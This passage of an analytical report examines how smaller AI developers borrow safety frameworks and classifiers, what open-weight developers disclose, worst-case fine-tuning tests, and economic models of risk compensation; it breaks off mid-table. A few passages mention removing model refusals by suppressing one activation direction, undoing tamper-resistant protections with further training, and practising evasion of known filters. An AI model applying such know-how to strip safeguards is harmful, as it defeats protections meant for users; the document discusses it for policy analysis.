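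California sets a higher threshold. Senate Bill 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework. The term covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same revenue figure.

Money from investors does not count as revenue, so a start-up that had raised $2 billion but released nothing, as Thinking Machines once had, would not be required to have a framework, however powerful its model. In California it would still have to report serious incidents if it had passed the computing threshold. NAVER earns far more than $500 million, but the law would apply to it only if it also had a large enough model. The veterinary company trains no models, so none of these rules apply to it.

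California's law requires the companies it covers to follow their own safety frameworks, which makes careless copying risky for them. If a covered company copies a promise to test every three months and then tests once a year, it has broken the law. The law doesn't cover smaller developers, so one that did the same would only be breaking a promise.

### When the original changes

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the best-known promise from its safety policy, the first of these frameworks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes earlier versions as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors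 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces it with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with rules for external review. Some of the new terms are stricter for Anthropic than before, particularly on what it must disclose, but the commitment is weaker on the point that mattered most in an emergency. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic cannot.

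A safety framework adapted from another company's does not automatically change when the original is revised. METR's pre-frontier template still includes its clause on halting development. In METR's December 2025 comparison, which used Anthropic's older policy, G42 and Magic were among eight companies with conditions for halting development. Unless these two smaller developers have since revised their policies, they now have a firmer written commitment to halting than Anthropic, which published first.

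A promise to pause restricts smaller developers little while their models are far below the thresholds. If their models get close, they will face the same argument that pausing achieves little when competitors continue, and it will be stronger in their case. A pause by Anthropic might slow the most advanced AI development a little, but a pause by a company a year behind would slow only that company. The argument is less convincing for an open-weight developer, because withholding its model keeps the public from getting weights they can alter, which a rival's closed model doesn't provide.

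Legal minimums could keep copied frameworks from weakening when the original does, but they leave developers considerable discretion. California requires large developers to describe their thresholds but lets them choose the thresholds. The EU Code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, and if the leading companies all dropped their promises to pause, a smaller one could argue that the state of the art no longer included such promises.

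NAVER replaced its framework five months after Anthropic rewrote its own. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) has no category for loss of control and no three-month test cycle. In the old grid, the instruction for the riskiest systems was "Do not deploy AI systems". The new one requires an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards, but does not specify what happens if the results are bad. NAVER does not mention Anthropic. It attributes the change to its new AI services, its use of several companies' models together, and a South Korean law that took effect in January 2026.

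These are good reasons for most of the rewrite. NAVER runs search and shopping services for tens of millions of people, and the new version requires its teams to examine each service, including any outside models in it. Nobody else can do this work for NAVER, and the 2024 framework, whose numbers appear borrowed, barely covered it. But NAVER could also have kept the old clause against releasing a dangerous model, which does not interfere with assessing a shopping assistant.

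## How much is borrowed and how much is given back

NAVER's first framework contains the same two numbers as Google DeepMind's, so a reader can guess that one company borrowed from the other. Borrowed classifiers and safety data are rarely this easy to trace, so it is hard to tell whether smaller developers borrow more than they give back.

### Signs of reuse

Researchers can look for reuse of a safety tool in several places, and each gives a different count.

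| Sign | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | How often computers fetched the files | Includes automated tests and omits customers of hosting companies |
| Declared parent model | Published models that someone made from the tool | Omits private versions and products that use the tool unchanged |
| Declared datasets | Published models trained on a particular collection | Omits every model whose maker left the field blank |
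| Code search | Public programs that name the tool | Omits private code |
| Citations | Researchers who discuss the tool | Omits companies that publish no papers |
| Technical reports | Developers who say they used the tool | Omits developers who used it without saying so |

Download counts are the easiest measure of use to find and perhaps the most misleading. If a start-up's test system downloads Llama Guard onto a fresh machine 20 times a day, it adds about 600 downloads a month, even if the classifier never reaches a product. The veterinary company might download the classifier once and use it to check every conversation for a year. If the company rented it from DeepInfra instead, it would add nothing to the count.

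Download counts and mentions in public code can give very different estimates of how much a model is used. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports more than 655,000 downloads of a small sentiment classification model but only 594 mentions of it in public code, across 449 projects, or about 1,100 downloads per mention. Private use and repeated downloads probably each explain some of the difference, but the two figures don't show how much.

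Citation counts can also give a wrong picture of who uses a tool. A simple count would treat Wu and colleagues as users of Llama Guard, although they cite it because they tested it. It would also miss the veterinary company, which uses Llama Guard every day but will never write a paper.

Technical reports are better evidence because the developer itself names the tool, as Moonshot did with Promptfoo. But a company may have a good reason not to disclose its filter, since an attacker who knows that a service runs Llama Guard can download a free copy and practise getting past it.

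### What the Hugging Face audits found

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of these traces, began with all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025. It found that developers had named the base model they started from for 29.6% of these models, and at least one training dataset for 7.1%.

In the first figure, the 70% of models with no named parent may include models trained from scratch, which have no parent. The second figure is harder to excuse, because nearly every model was trained on some data. A count of models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations, would include only those whose developers disclosed using it. Unless developers who use safety data disclose their sources much more often than others do, most of that reuse can't be counted.

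Models that attract some interest are better documented. Jewitt and colleagues took models with at least one "like" from a user and added their ancestors, but could link only about 26% of the resulting 152,246 models to a dataset, directly or through an ancestor.

They then searched GitHub for the models' full names and found matches in Python files from 194,674 projects. A name can appear in a comment or a list, so they analysed the structure of the code to check that it loaded the model. About 14% of the projects failed this check. A search for Llama Guard would need the same check, and it would still probably miss products that send their messages to a hosted copy instead of loading the model themselves.

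Nguyen and colleagues traced models along more routes, starting with 16,977 that a security database had flagged as unsafe, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. They found 22.1% of these in at least one public project. They also traced the flagged models to 419 further models trained from them, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications running on Hugging Face. Safety classifiers, which were not among the flagged models, can spread in the same ways.

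Their work also shows that a mention of a model may mean little. The flagged models appeared in more than 5,000 projects, but only 817 remained when the researchers kept only Python files that were not tests. Some of the excluded projects used other programming languages, so the drop doesn't measure false matches alone. Even so, a study that counted every mention as a working product would greatly overstate the number of products.

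Most models on Hugging Face have few downloads, so averages across the whole site are hard to interpret. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected 2,942,466 model records and found that only 97,940, about 3%, had more than 100 downloads. They generated for each of these a "bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what went into the model. The basic fields were always complete, but information about limitations and safety risks was often thin or missing, even though these were the more widely used models.

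People who reuse models often don't know the models' full history either. For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build them into software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. A bank that adapts someone's modified version of PolyGuard may therefore not know that the classifier began as an Alibaba model. The true shares could be even lower, because only about one in 20 of the people invited at random replied, and those who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply.

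### Credit for borrowed work

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 mainly require borrowers to keep the licence text and copyright notice with any copy they pass on. Jewitt and colleagues examined 2,104 links between an application and a model in which the model came with both a licence text and a copyright notice. The application kept the model's copyright notice in 121 cases, or 5.75%.

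The figure is better evidence that reuse is hard to trace than that borrowers are ignoring almost the only thing their suppliers asked for. Many of these applications probably don't pass on a copy of the model. A program that tells the user's computer to fetch a model from Hugging Face contains only the model's name, and its author probably doesn't owe a notice for that.

Large developers are also careless about licence documents, so small developers who reuse their work may have no notice to preserve. Anthropic labels HH-RLHF with the MIT licence, but the dataset doesn't include the licence's full text. Jewitt and colleagues checked 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations and found both the licence text and a copyright notice in seven of them.

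### A better count of classifier use

These studies cover models of every kind, so they can't show how many products run Llama Guard or any other safety classifier. Finding that out would require three samples. The first would be public applications that load a language model or call a hosted one. The second would be open-weight developers who had published a model in the past year, chosen at random because choosing the most popular would bring in mainly large companies. The third would be businesses whose code is private, and researchers would have to ask them in confidence.

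For the public applications, the researchers would list every name under which each classifier is available, including those used by hosts such as Cloudflare and in packages such as Mozilla.ai's. They would search for these names, discard tests and examples, and check what each remaining program does with the classifier's result. If a program records "unsafe" but shows the answer anyway, the classifier isn't protecting anyone. The researchers would also record each classifier's downloads on the same day every month, keeping monthly figures separate from all-time totals.

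Reviewers would then need to read some of the code to estimate the search's errors. Imagine that a search of 10,000 applications flags 400. Reviewers read 200 of these and find that 170 really use a classifier, which suggests 340 genuine cases among the 400. They also read 400 of the 9,600 unflagged applications and find four that use a classifier, which suggests about 96 missed cases. The total estimate is 436 applications, or 4.4%. Because the estimate of missed cases is based on only four finds, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 245, so most of the extra reading should go into the unflagged group.

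The study could also look for undeclared descendants of each classifier. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that compare two models' weights to judge whether they were trained independently. They warn that mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. Comparing each suspected guard model with a dozen well-known classifiers would take far fewer. A major limitation is that the tests can miss models trained on a classifier's outputs. For example, a developer can use Llama Guard to label a million messages and train a new model on the labels. The new model depends heavily on Meta's work, but its weights may have nothing in common with Llama Guard's.

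### What open-weight developers report

Measuring what developers give back is no easier. Olson and Zeckhauser could compare each country's defence spending with its national product, but AI developers rarely publish what they spend on safety. Researchers have to rely on what developers release and what they write about their models.

Casper and colleagues audited the reports that accompany popular open-weight models, and published the results in a journal in March 2026. They selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released a general-purpose model that year. They then checked how much information the documentation for each organisation's most downloaded model contained on five kinds of safeguard. The table gives the results for the two kinds mentioned in any of the documentation.

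| Model | Developer | Choosing training data for safety | Tests under hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A whole section | No mention |
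| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten reported training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or marking it so that others could trace its copies.

All six developers that mentioned their data are large companies, while three of the four that didn't are smaller than most of those six. This fits the exploitation view, but ten cases are too few to show a pattern, and a list of the most downloaded models leaves out the typical small developer. Casper and colleagues also looked at several image and video models that people had used to make deepfakes. Among these developers, Black Forest Labs, a start-up, included a few sentences on choosing data for safety, while the much larger Tencent included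 none.

Casper and colleagues say that nobody should use the table as a scorecard. They warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. DeepSeek, for example, may have removed dangerous material from its training data without writing about it. They also recorded only how much a developer wrote, which may not reflect how much work it did.

Whether a developer publishes its safety methods still affects how much it gives back. If DeepSeek found a good way to filter its data and kept it private, its own users benefited but other developers learned nothing. The table is therefore better evidence of how much developers share than of how safe their models are.

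It can be unfair even as a measure of sharing. Casper and colleagues observe that outside testers have generally undone the protections in tamper-resistant models within a few hundred steps of further training. A developer that skips a technique because it barely works isn't taking advantage of anyone. Most of the audited models also came out before August 2025, when OpenAI described its test under hostile fine-tuning, so their developers couldn't have copied the test before release. Developers of newer models have less excuse, because they can follow OpenAI's description and use free software that other researchers have released for the purpose.

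### What they have released

The audit covers only safeguards that raise special problems for open-weight models, so it leaves out safety classifiers and ordinary safety training. Its table therefore doesn't credit Alibaba for Qwen3Guard, IBM for Granite Guardian, or NVIDIA for NemoGuard. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the omission in a footnote and call these classifiers meaningful contributions.

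Some of these contributions are better than the tools that smaller developers supposedly borrow from frontier laboratories. The next table gives F1 scores, out of 100, from Wu and colleagues' comparison of 18 classifiers.

| Classifier | Parameters | Maker | Users' prompts | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Meta | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | OpenAI | 87.0 | 81.4 |
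| NemotronGuard | 8 billion | NVIDIA | 86.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | Alibaba | 85.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Alibaba | 88.4 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | Alibaba | 88.3 | 86.1 |
| PolyGuard | 8 billion | Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2 | 91.2 | 84.2 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard model is one-twentieth the size of Llama Guard 4 and scored 19 points higher on both prompts and answers. Small companies with one cheap processor could probably run it, as could large developers such as Meta.

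Alibaba may have had some advantage in this test, because Wu and colleagues labeled the examples by a majority vote of three models, one of which was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus. But the other two came from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and one vote in three seems unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA are large companies, so their releases show that open-weight developers contribute a great deal but do not show whether smaller ones do. Mistral's Shieldstral, which the company shares through ROOST, is a better example of a smaller developer's contribution.

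OpenGuardrails comes from a much smaller company. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a classifier and the software for running it, both free under Apache 2.0. The deployer can change the list of forbidden subjects and the classifier's threshold with each message. A children's game could use one classifier with strict settings for its public chat and looser ones for its staff.

Wang and Li also translated 97,000 examples into Chinese from five existing safety collections, most of them by academic researchers, and released them all. A Chinese developer can now train or test a filter without paying for the translation. The examples mostly reflect what people writing in English asked about, so they may include few cases of fraud that works only on a Chinese payment app, or of slang invented to get round Chinese moderators.

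In Wang and Li's own tests, their classifier averaged 87.4 on Chinese prompts, and the best version of Qwen3Guard averaged 85.9. The lead is small, and the Chinese tests came from four of the five collections that Wang and Li translated, so their classifier had an advantage if it learned from similar examples. Testing both classifiers on new conversations labelled by someone else would show whether the lead holds.

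Reuse can also be hard to trace, as it is with OpenGuardrails. Wang and Li say they started from "a 14B dense base model", which doesn't identify the company that trained it, probably at considerable expense. That company couldn't tell from this description that OpenGuardrails was built on its model. The motive for the release is also partly commercial, as Wang and Li mention that their company sells training services to customers who need the classifier to follow local laws. Economists expect this kind of private return to lead small members to contribute.

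### Weights as a contribution

A developer that publishes nothing about safety can still help safety researchers by publishing its model. DeepSeek-R1's documentation mentions none of the five safeguards in the audit, yet Casper and colleagues credit its release with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The documentation for Z.AI's GLM-4.5 also mentions none of the five, but a smaller model from the same family was the teacher in the *Open Character Training* experiments, whose team included a researcher from Anthropic.

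Thinking Machines makes a similar argument. It points out that researchers discovered how shallow a model's refusals are because they could examine open weights directly. For example, they found they could remove refusals by suppressing a single direction in the model's internal activity. Closed laboratories also learn from this research, since their own models may have the same weakness.

Not every open-weight release contributes to safety. The same discovery also gave the public an easy way to remove refusals from any model it can download, and open weights help criminals as well as researchers. But counting only classifiers and papers underrates the contribution of developers like DeepSeek and overstates how generous the frontier laboratories are by comparison.

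### Worst-case tests, from gpt-oss to Inkling

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so testing only the released version can miss risks. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

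The conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. If OpenAI's own specialists couldn't get gpt-oss to outperform o3, a less skilled group probably couldn't either, at least with the methods of the time.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to check the method. METR (2025) examined how the company had tested for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, but did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. Other developers can therefore borrow a procedure that independent experts have examined, which is more useful than a description alone.

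When Casper and colleagues did their audit, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines reported one for Inkling in July 2026 and credited OpenAI with the framework.

The two tests may not be equally demanding. In its model card, Thinking Machines describes versions of Inkling with their refusals suppressed, which show what the model can already do. Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to get better at the dangerous tasks. A hypothetical model might answer five of 100 dangerous questions as released, 40 with its refusals suppressed, and 60 after training on similar questions. A developer that only suppressed refusals would report 40, although a determined group could reach 60.

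Thinking Machines also published its conclusion about the altered models without the scores behind it, so other developers can copy the approach but can't compare their results. It did publish scores for ordinary use. On FORTRESS, a test that pairs adversarial prompts with harmless ones, Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial part and 95.9% on the harmless part. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0% and 98.5%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% and 55.1%. The model card lists these scores together, so customers can see that Inkling is much harder to misuse than DeepSeek's model and much less likely than Claude to refuse a harmless question.

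Four outside organizations tested Inkling, each for different risks. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how Inkling treats vulnerable people, such as users with eating disorders. FAR.AI covered weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. A ten-person company could hardly arrange similar testing. Thinking Machines has since promised grants for safety research on Tinker, its fine-tuning service.

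Thinking Machines also argues for releasing powerful models in stages, starting with monitored access for people who defend computer systems and opening the weights only if the evidence supports it. According to Axios, its founder, Mira Murati, was at OpenAI in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. But anyone could download Inkling's weights from the day of its release, so the public stages remain a plan for later models. The company says it will publish more detailed criteria for moving from one stage to the next, which other open-weight developers could use.

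In deciding to release Inkling, Thinking Machines mainly asked whether the model would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This test is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available, but it works less well when every developer uses it. If each new model is 2% more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully call the increase immaterial, but the danger doubles after 35 releases. The test also makes each developer's decision depend on how carefully other companies decided to release their models.

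## Whether free safety tools displace developers' own safety work

Thinking Machines recommended a filter such as Meta's Llama Guard for Inkling instead of supplying one. If no free filter had existed, the company might have built its own, or it might have released Inkling with no advice about filters. Meta's tool displaced safety work only in the first case.

A free tool can change a developer's behaviour in three ways. The developer may spend less on safety because the tool does part of the job, which economists call crowding out. It may take more risk because it feels protected, which they call risk compensation. Or it may spend more because the tool makes its own safety work more productive. The veterinary company could do all three at once by cancelling its plan to build a filter, letting the assistant discuss medicines, and paying a vet to write rules for the classifier.

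### When the tool replaces the developer's work

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) models people who each decide how much to contribute to a public good. According to Barbieri and Malueg, most graduate economics courses now teach results from the paper, including crowding out. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Public Goods* add a government contribution to the private ones, and a free safety tool can take the place of that contribution in the model.

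Suppose a developer wants 2 units of protection, and each unit takes an engineer a month to build. If a free classifier provides 1.5 units, the developer supplies only the remaining 0.5. If the classifier provides 3 units, the developer supplies nothing, like the small country in the alliance model.

This is approximate, because free protection also makes the developer richer. If the developer spends a tenth of any extra resources on safety, it will now want 2.15 units and supply 0.65 of them itself.

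So far nobody is less safe, and the engineer has gained more than a month for other work. Safety falls when the developer overestimates the tool. If the developer believes the classifier provides 1.5 units, but it provides only 0.3 on the developer's own product, the developer still supplies 0.5 and ends up with 0.8, instead of the 2 it would have had without the tool. The veterinary company could make this mistake by assuming that Llama Guard catches overdoses.

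Even a poor free tool can't displace safety work that a developer would never have done. Many tiny companies would probably have done none, so displacement is a bigger concern for developers that already have safety staff.

Bergstrom and colleagues also found that a small transfer of wealth between contributors doesn't change the total amount of the public good. Suppose a laboratory and a start-up both pay for a shared set of safety tests, and the laboratory gives the start-up $100,000. In the model, the start-up spends all of it on the tests, and the laboratory cuts its own spending on them by the same amount. A laboratory that wants more testing may therefore achieve little by giving other contributors money. The result doesn't apply if the start-up was contributing nothing before, or if it values doing the work itself.

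### When the tool makes the developer's work more productive

Now suppose that safety is worth 2·√(R·g) to the developer, where R is the amount of protection in the free tool and g is the developer's own work, which costs 1 per unit. One more unit of its own work is worth √(R/g). The developer stops when that value falls to 1, which happens when g equals R. If R rises from 1 to 4, the developer's own work also rises from 1 to 4.

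| Free tool (R) | Own work if the tool replaces it | Own work if the tool makes it more productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

The dispute is therefore about whether a better tool lowers the value of the developer's next hour of safety work, which would make the tool and the work substitutes, or raises it, which would make them complements. The square-root formula is an extreme case because it makes the developer's own work worthless without the tool.

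Many tools replace some of a developer's safety work while making other work more valuable or necessary. Llama Guard replaces the months a company might have spent labelling abusive messages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also replaces a training run, but it needs a written policy, which makes expert knowledge, such as a vet's knowledge of doses, more valuable. A red-teaming tool such as garak can replace testing by hand, but it finds faults that the company must then spend time fixing. A framework template saves a developer the writing, but if the developer keeps the promises it has copied, it has to pay for tests it might never have planned.

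A fall in total safety spending therefore doesn't always mean that users are less protected. If the veterinary company drops 30 hours of labelling insults and adds 20 hours of checking doses, it spends 10 fewer hours on safety, but its customers' pets are better protected.

### What happened when cars became safer

Economists have studied risk compensation mostly in drivers. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" since American safety regulation began. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that more deaths among people outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them. A developer that feels protected by a safety filter could likewise take more risks and endanger people who never chose to use its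 product.

Later researchers disagreed about the size of the effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

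These disputes are hard to settle with national statistics, which don't show who bought the safer cars. For *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. During that time, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get either device, but neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues inferred that drivers had used the added protection to travel faster.

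That inference goes further than the data. They had no records of speed, and before weighting, their sample contained only 16 accidents with evident injuries or worse. Government engineers had estimated that early airbags would cut the chance of injury by 20%, which would be very hard to detect with so few cases. The study's finding about who buys safety devices is more useful here. If careful developers are the first to install classifiers, their products will have fewer accidents than other companies' even if the classifiers do nothing.

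Racing drivers seem to compensate more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that Formula One drivers from 1963 to 1973 became more reckless as their cars became safer, leaving the number of casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers have more to gain from speed than commuters do, because it can win them a race. AI developers competing to release the best model are probably more like racing drivers than the veterinary company is.

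### A developer that holds back out of caution

*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to a single AI developer. Other people do an amount S of safety work, and the developer then chooses the capability C of the system it deploys. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The developer's payoff is C + k if it avoids a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't, where k is the value of life without the system.

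A small increase in C raises the developer's reward by a proportion of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a proportion of 1/S. The developer does best when these are equal, so it chooses C = S − k, or 0 if S is less than k. The next table sets k at 1, and its last column shows the results if capability above 1 brings the developer no further benefit.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance if C cannot exceed 1 |
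|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

Without a limit on C, each doubling of safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. With the limit, safety work first increases the danger, because it makes the developer willing to deploy something, and then reduces it. Aeroplanes followed a similar path. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once most people who wanted to fly were flying, further improvements made flying much safer.

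This result holds only if the developer would rather go without the system than suffer a catastrophe, and if safety concerns currently make it hold back a great deal. It also assumes that the developer responds at once. In practice, building a more capable system may take years, and the safety work reduces risk in the meantime.

One person who replied to the post doubted that AI developers were holding back much. If they aren't, they have little caution to relax, and safety work simply helps. The post's author agreed that this was probably true for now, but expected it to change once AI systems brought much larger benefits and risks. It may be changing already. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. If developers do slow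 down, a free safety tool could give them a reason to speed up again.

The same reply argued that even when everyone is cautious, the greatest danger comes from whichever developer most underestimates the risk. Much safety research helps people agree on how large the risk is, which brings that developer's estimate closer to everyone else's. This seems to favour giving away tests over filters, because a filter mostly reassures the company that installs it, while a red-teaming tool can also alarm the company by finding a fault. Another commenter recommended telling people when a safety measure achieves less than they think, which a laboratory could do by publishing a classifier's error rates prominently.

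For the veterinary company, capability might mean the range of questions its assistant answers. Without a filter, the company might allow only questions about feeding and opening hours. With one, it might also allow questions about medicines. If the assistant then answers 1,000 of these a month and gets five dangerously wrong, the filter has led to five dangerous answers and 995 useful ones. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how bad the five are and whom the pet owners would otherwise have asked.

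### Competition between developers

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues in which companies must choose between safety and performance. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems with human values and share it with every company. A system with the same performance would then be safer. But each company could take a little more risk to outperform its rivals, and this competition can cancel the whole safety benefit.

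Competition doesn't have this effect when companies are already at a "performance boundary", where further gains would be too expensive. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at this boundary, so they may benefit most from a free tool. Somewhat cautious companies still have room to take more risk, and only a large improvement in safety is sure to help them.

Total risk can even rise in the model, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Llama Guard doesn't meet the first condition, because a classifier that screens chat messages would do little to control a far more capable system. The more realistic concern is that competition cancels part of the benefit.

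*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a related question, how cheaper computing affects the risk of a disaster. Each developer in the paper's model divides its computing between performance and safety. α measures how quickly safety improves with computing, β measures how quickly performance improves with computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

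Suppose, for example, that a developer has a 90% chance of not causing a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, and doubles its computing for both purposes. This multiplies the odds by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds fall to about 7.6 to 1, or 88%. If θ is 0.5, they rise to about 10.7 to 1, or 91%.

Unlike computing power, a classifier can't make a model more capable. Jensen and colleagues' result therefore applies only to the money that a free tool saves, which the developer can spend on anything. They also checked their claims by solving many numerical cases but did not prove them.

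Jensen and colleagues also examined mistaken beliefs about safety, which are closer to the worry about free tools. A developer that thinks safety is cheap sees less need to spend on it. They found that if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and one developer believes safety is far easier than its competitor does, it is safer to subsidise the competitor. A release that convinces a careless company it has solved safety could therefore do harm that outweighs the savings.

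*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed as more firms enter the race.

Below a critical number of firms, each expects to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. In the UChicago News article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would affect firms even if they dropped out, so "they may as well participate". Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race. Below the critical number, it may also make the race safer because each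 firm can do more safety work, but above that number the effect on safety reverses.

If a free tool acts like extra resources, releasing it could reduce danger in a market with a few developers but increase it in a crowded one. A classifier saves very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, though, so any effect from the added resources is probably small. The veterinary company isn't in this race. The model is more relevant to large laboratories that share research methods with each other than to most users of Llama Guard.

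A better safety method could also make competitors more cautious. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms choosing how fast to develop AI, with a risk of disaster once the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold. Equally advanced firms both pause if they are slightly above the threshold but race if they are far above it. An advance that raised the threshold could therefore lead two racing firms to pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. Shared tests that reveal what each firm's model can do might therefore help too.

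### Evidence from developers

All these models assume that developers respond to changes in risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, because participants' unsafe choices followed the state of the competition and not the level of risk. If developers behave the same way, making AI safer would not by itself make them more reckless, but being behind would. Smaller developers are usually behind, so they would be prone to recklessness whether or not they use free tools. However, this is only one experiment, and people playing a game don't have to answer to customers or regulators.

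Evidence from real AI developers is much harder to interpret. *Notes on risk compensation* raises the possibility that training models on human feedback made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable systems. Its author knew of no attempt to measure risk compensation in AI or other areas of catastrophic risk, and warned that a delayed response would be easy to miss. If downloading a classifier led a company to release a riskier product, the release would be unlikely to come within a month.

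Mistral built Shieldstral although it could have used a free classifier, so free tools don't always stop smaller developers from building their own. Thinking Machines left the filter to others but put a good deal of work into testing. It may have moved effort from filtering to testing, or it may never have planned to build a filter. A company that cancelled safety work because of a free tool would have little reason to announce it, and outsiders couldn't infer the cancellation from what its technical reports leave out.

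Shared security software is a partial comparison. The grants that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic helped fund for open-source security show that large users of free software will sometimes pay to make it safer. The grants don't show whether these companies would have spent more on security if they had written the software themselves. They are also weak evidence about a ten-person company, which has much less to spend and could reasonably expect the laboratories to fix the worst flaws anyway.

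### A study that could settle it

Comparing companies that use a free classifier with companies that don't would repeat the mistake Winston and colleagues warned about, because the more careful companies may have installed it first. Researchers can't withhold a public tool from half of the companies, but they can offer installation help to a randomly chosen group. This help should cover only installation, since general safety advice would affect the results.

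Before the offer and for at least a year afterwards, researchers would record the hours each company's staff spend on each kind of safety work, the tasks its product can perform, and how often the product gives harmful answers to a private set of questions. The table shows how each effect alone would appear in these measurements if the tool works.

| Effect | Staff hours on safety | Product's range of tasks | Harmful answers to the same questions |
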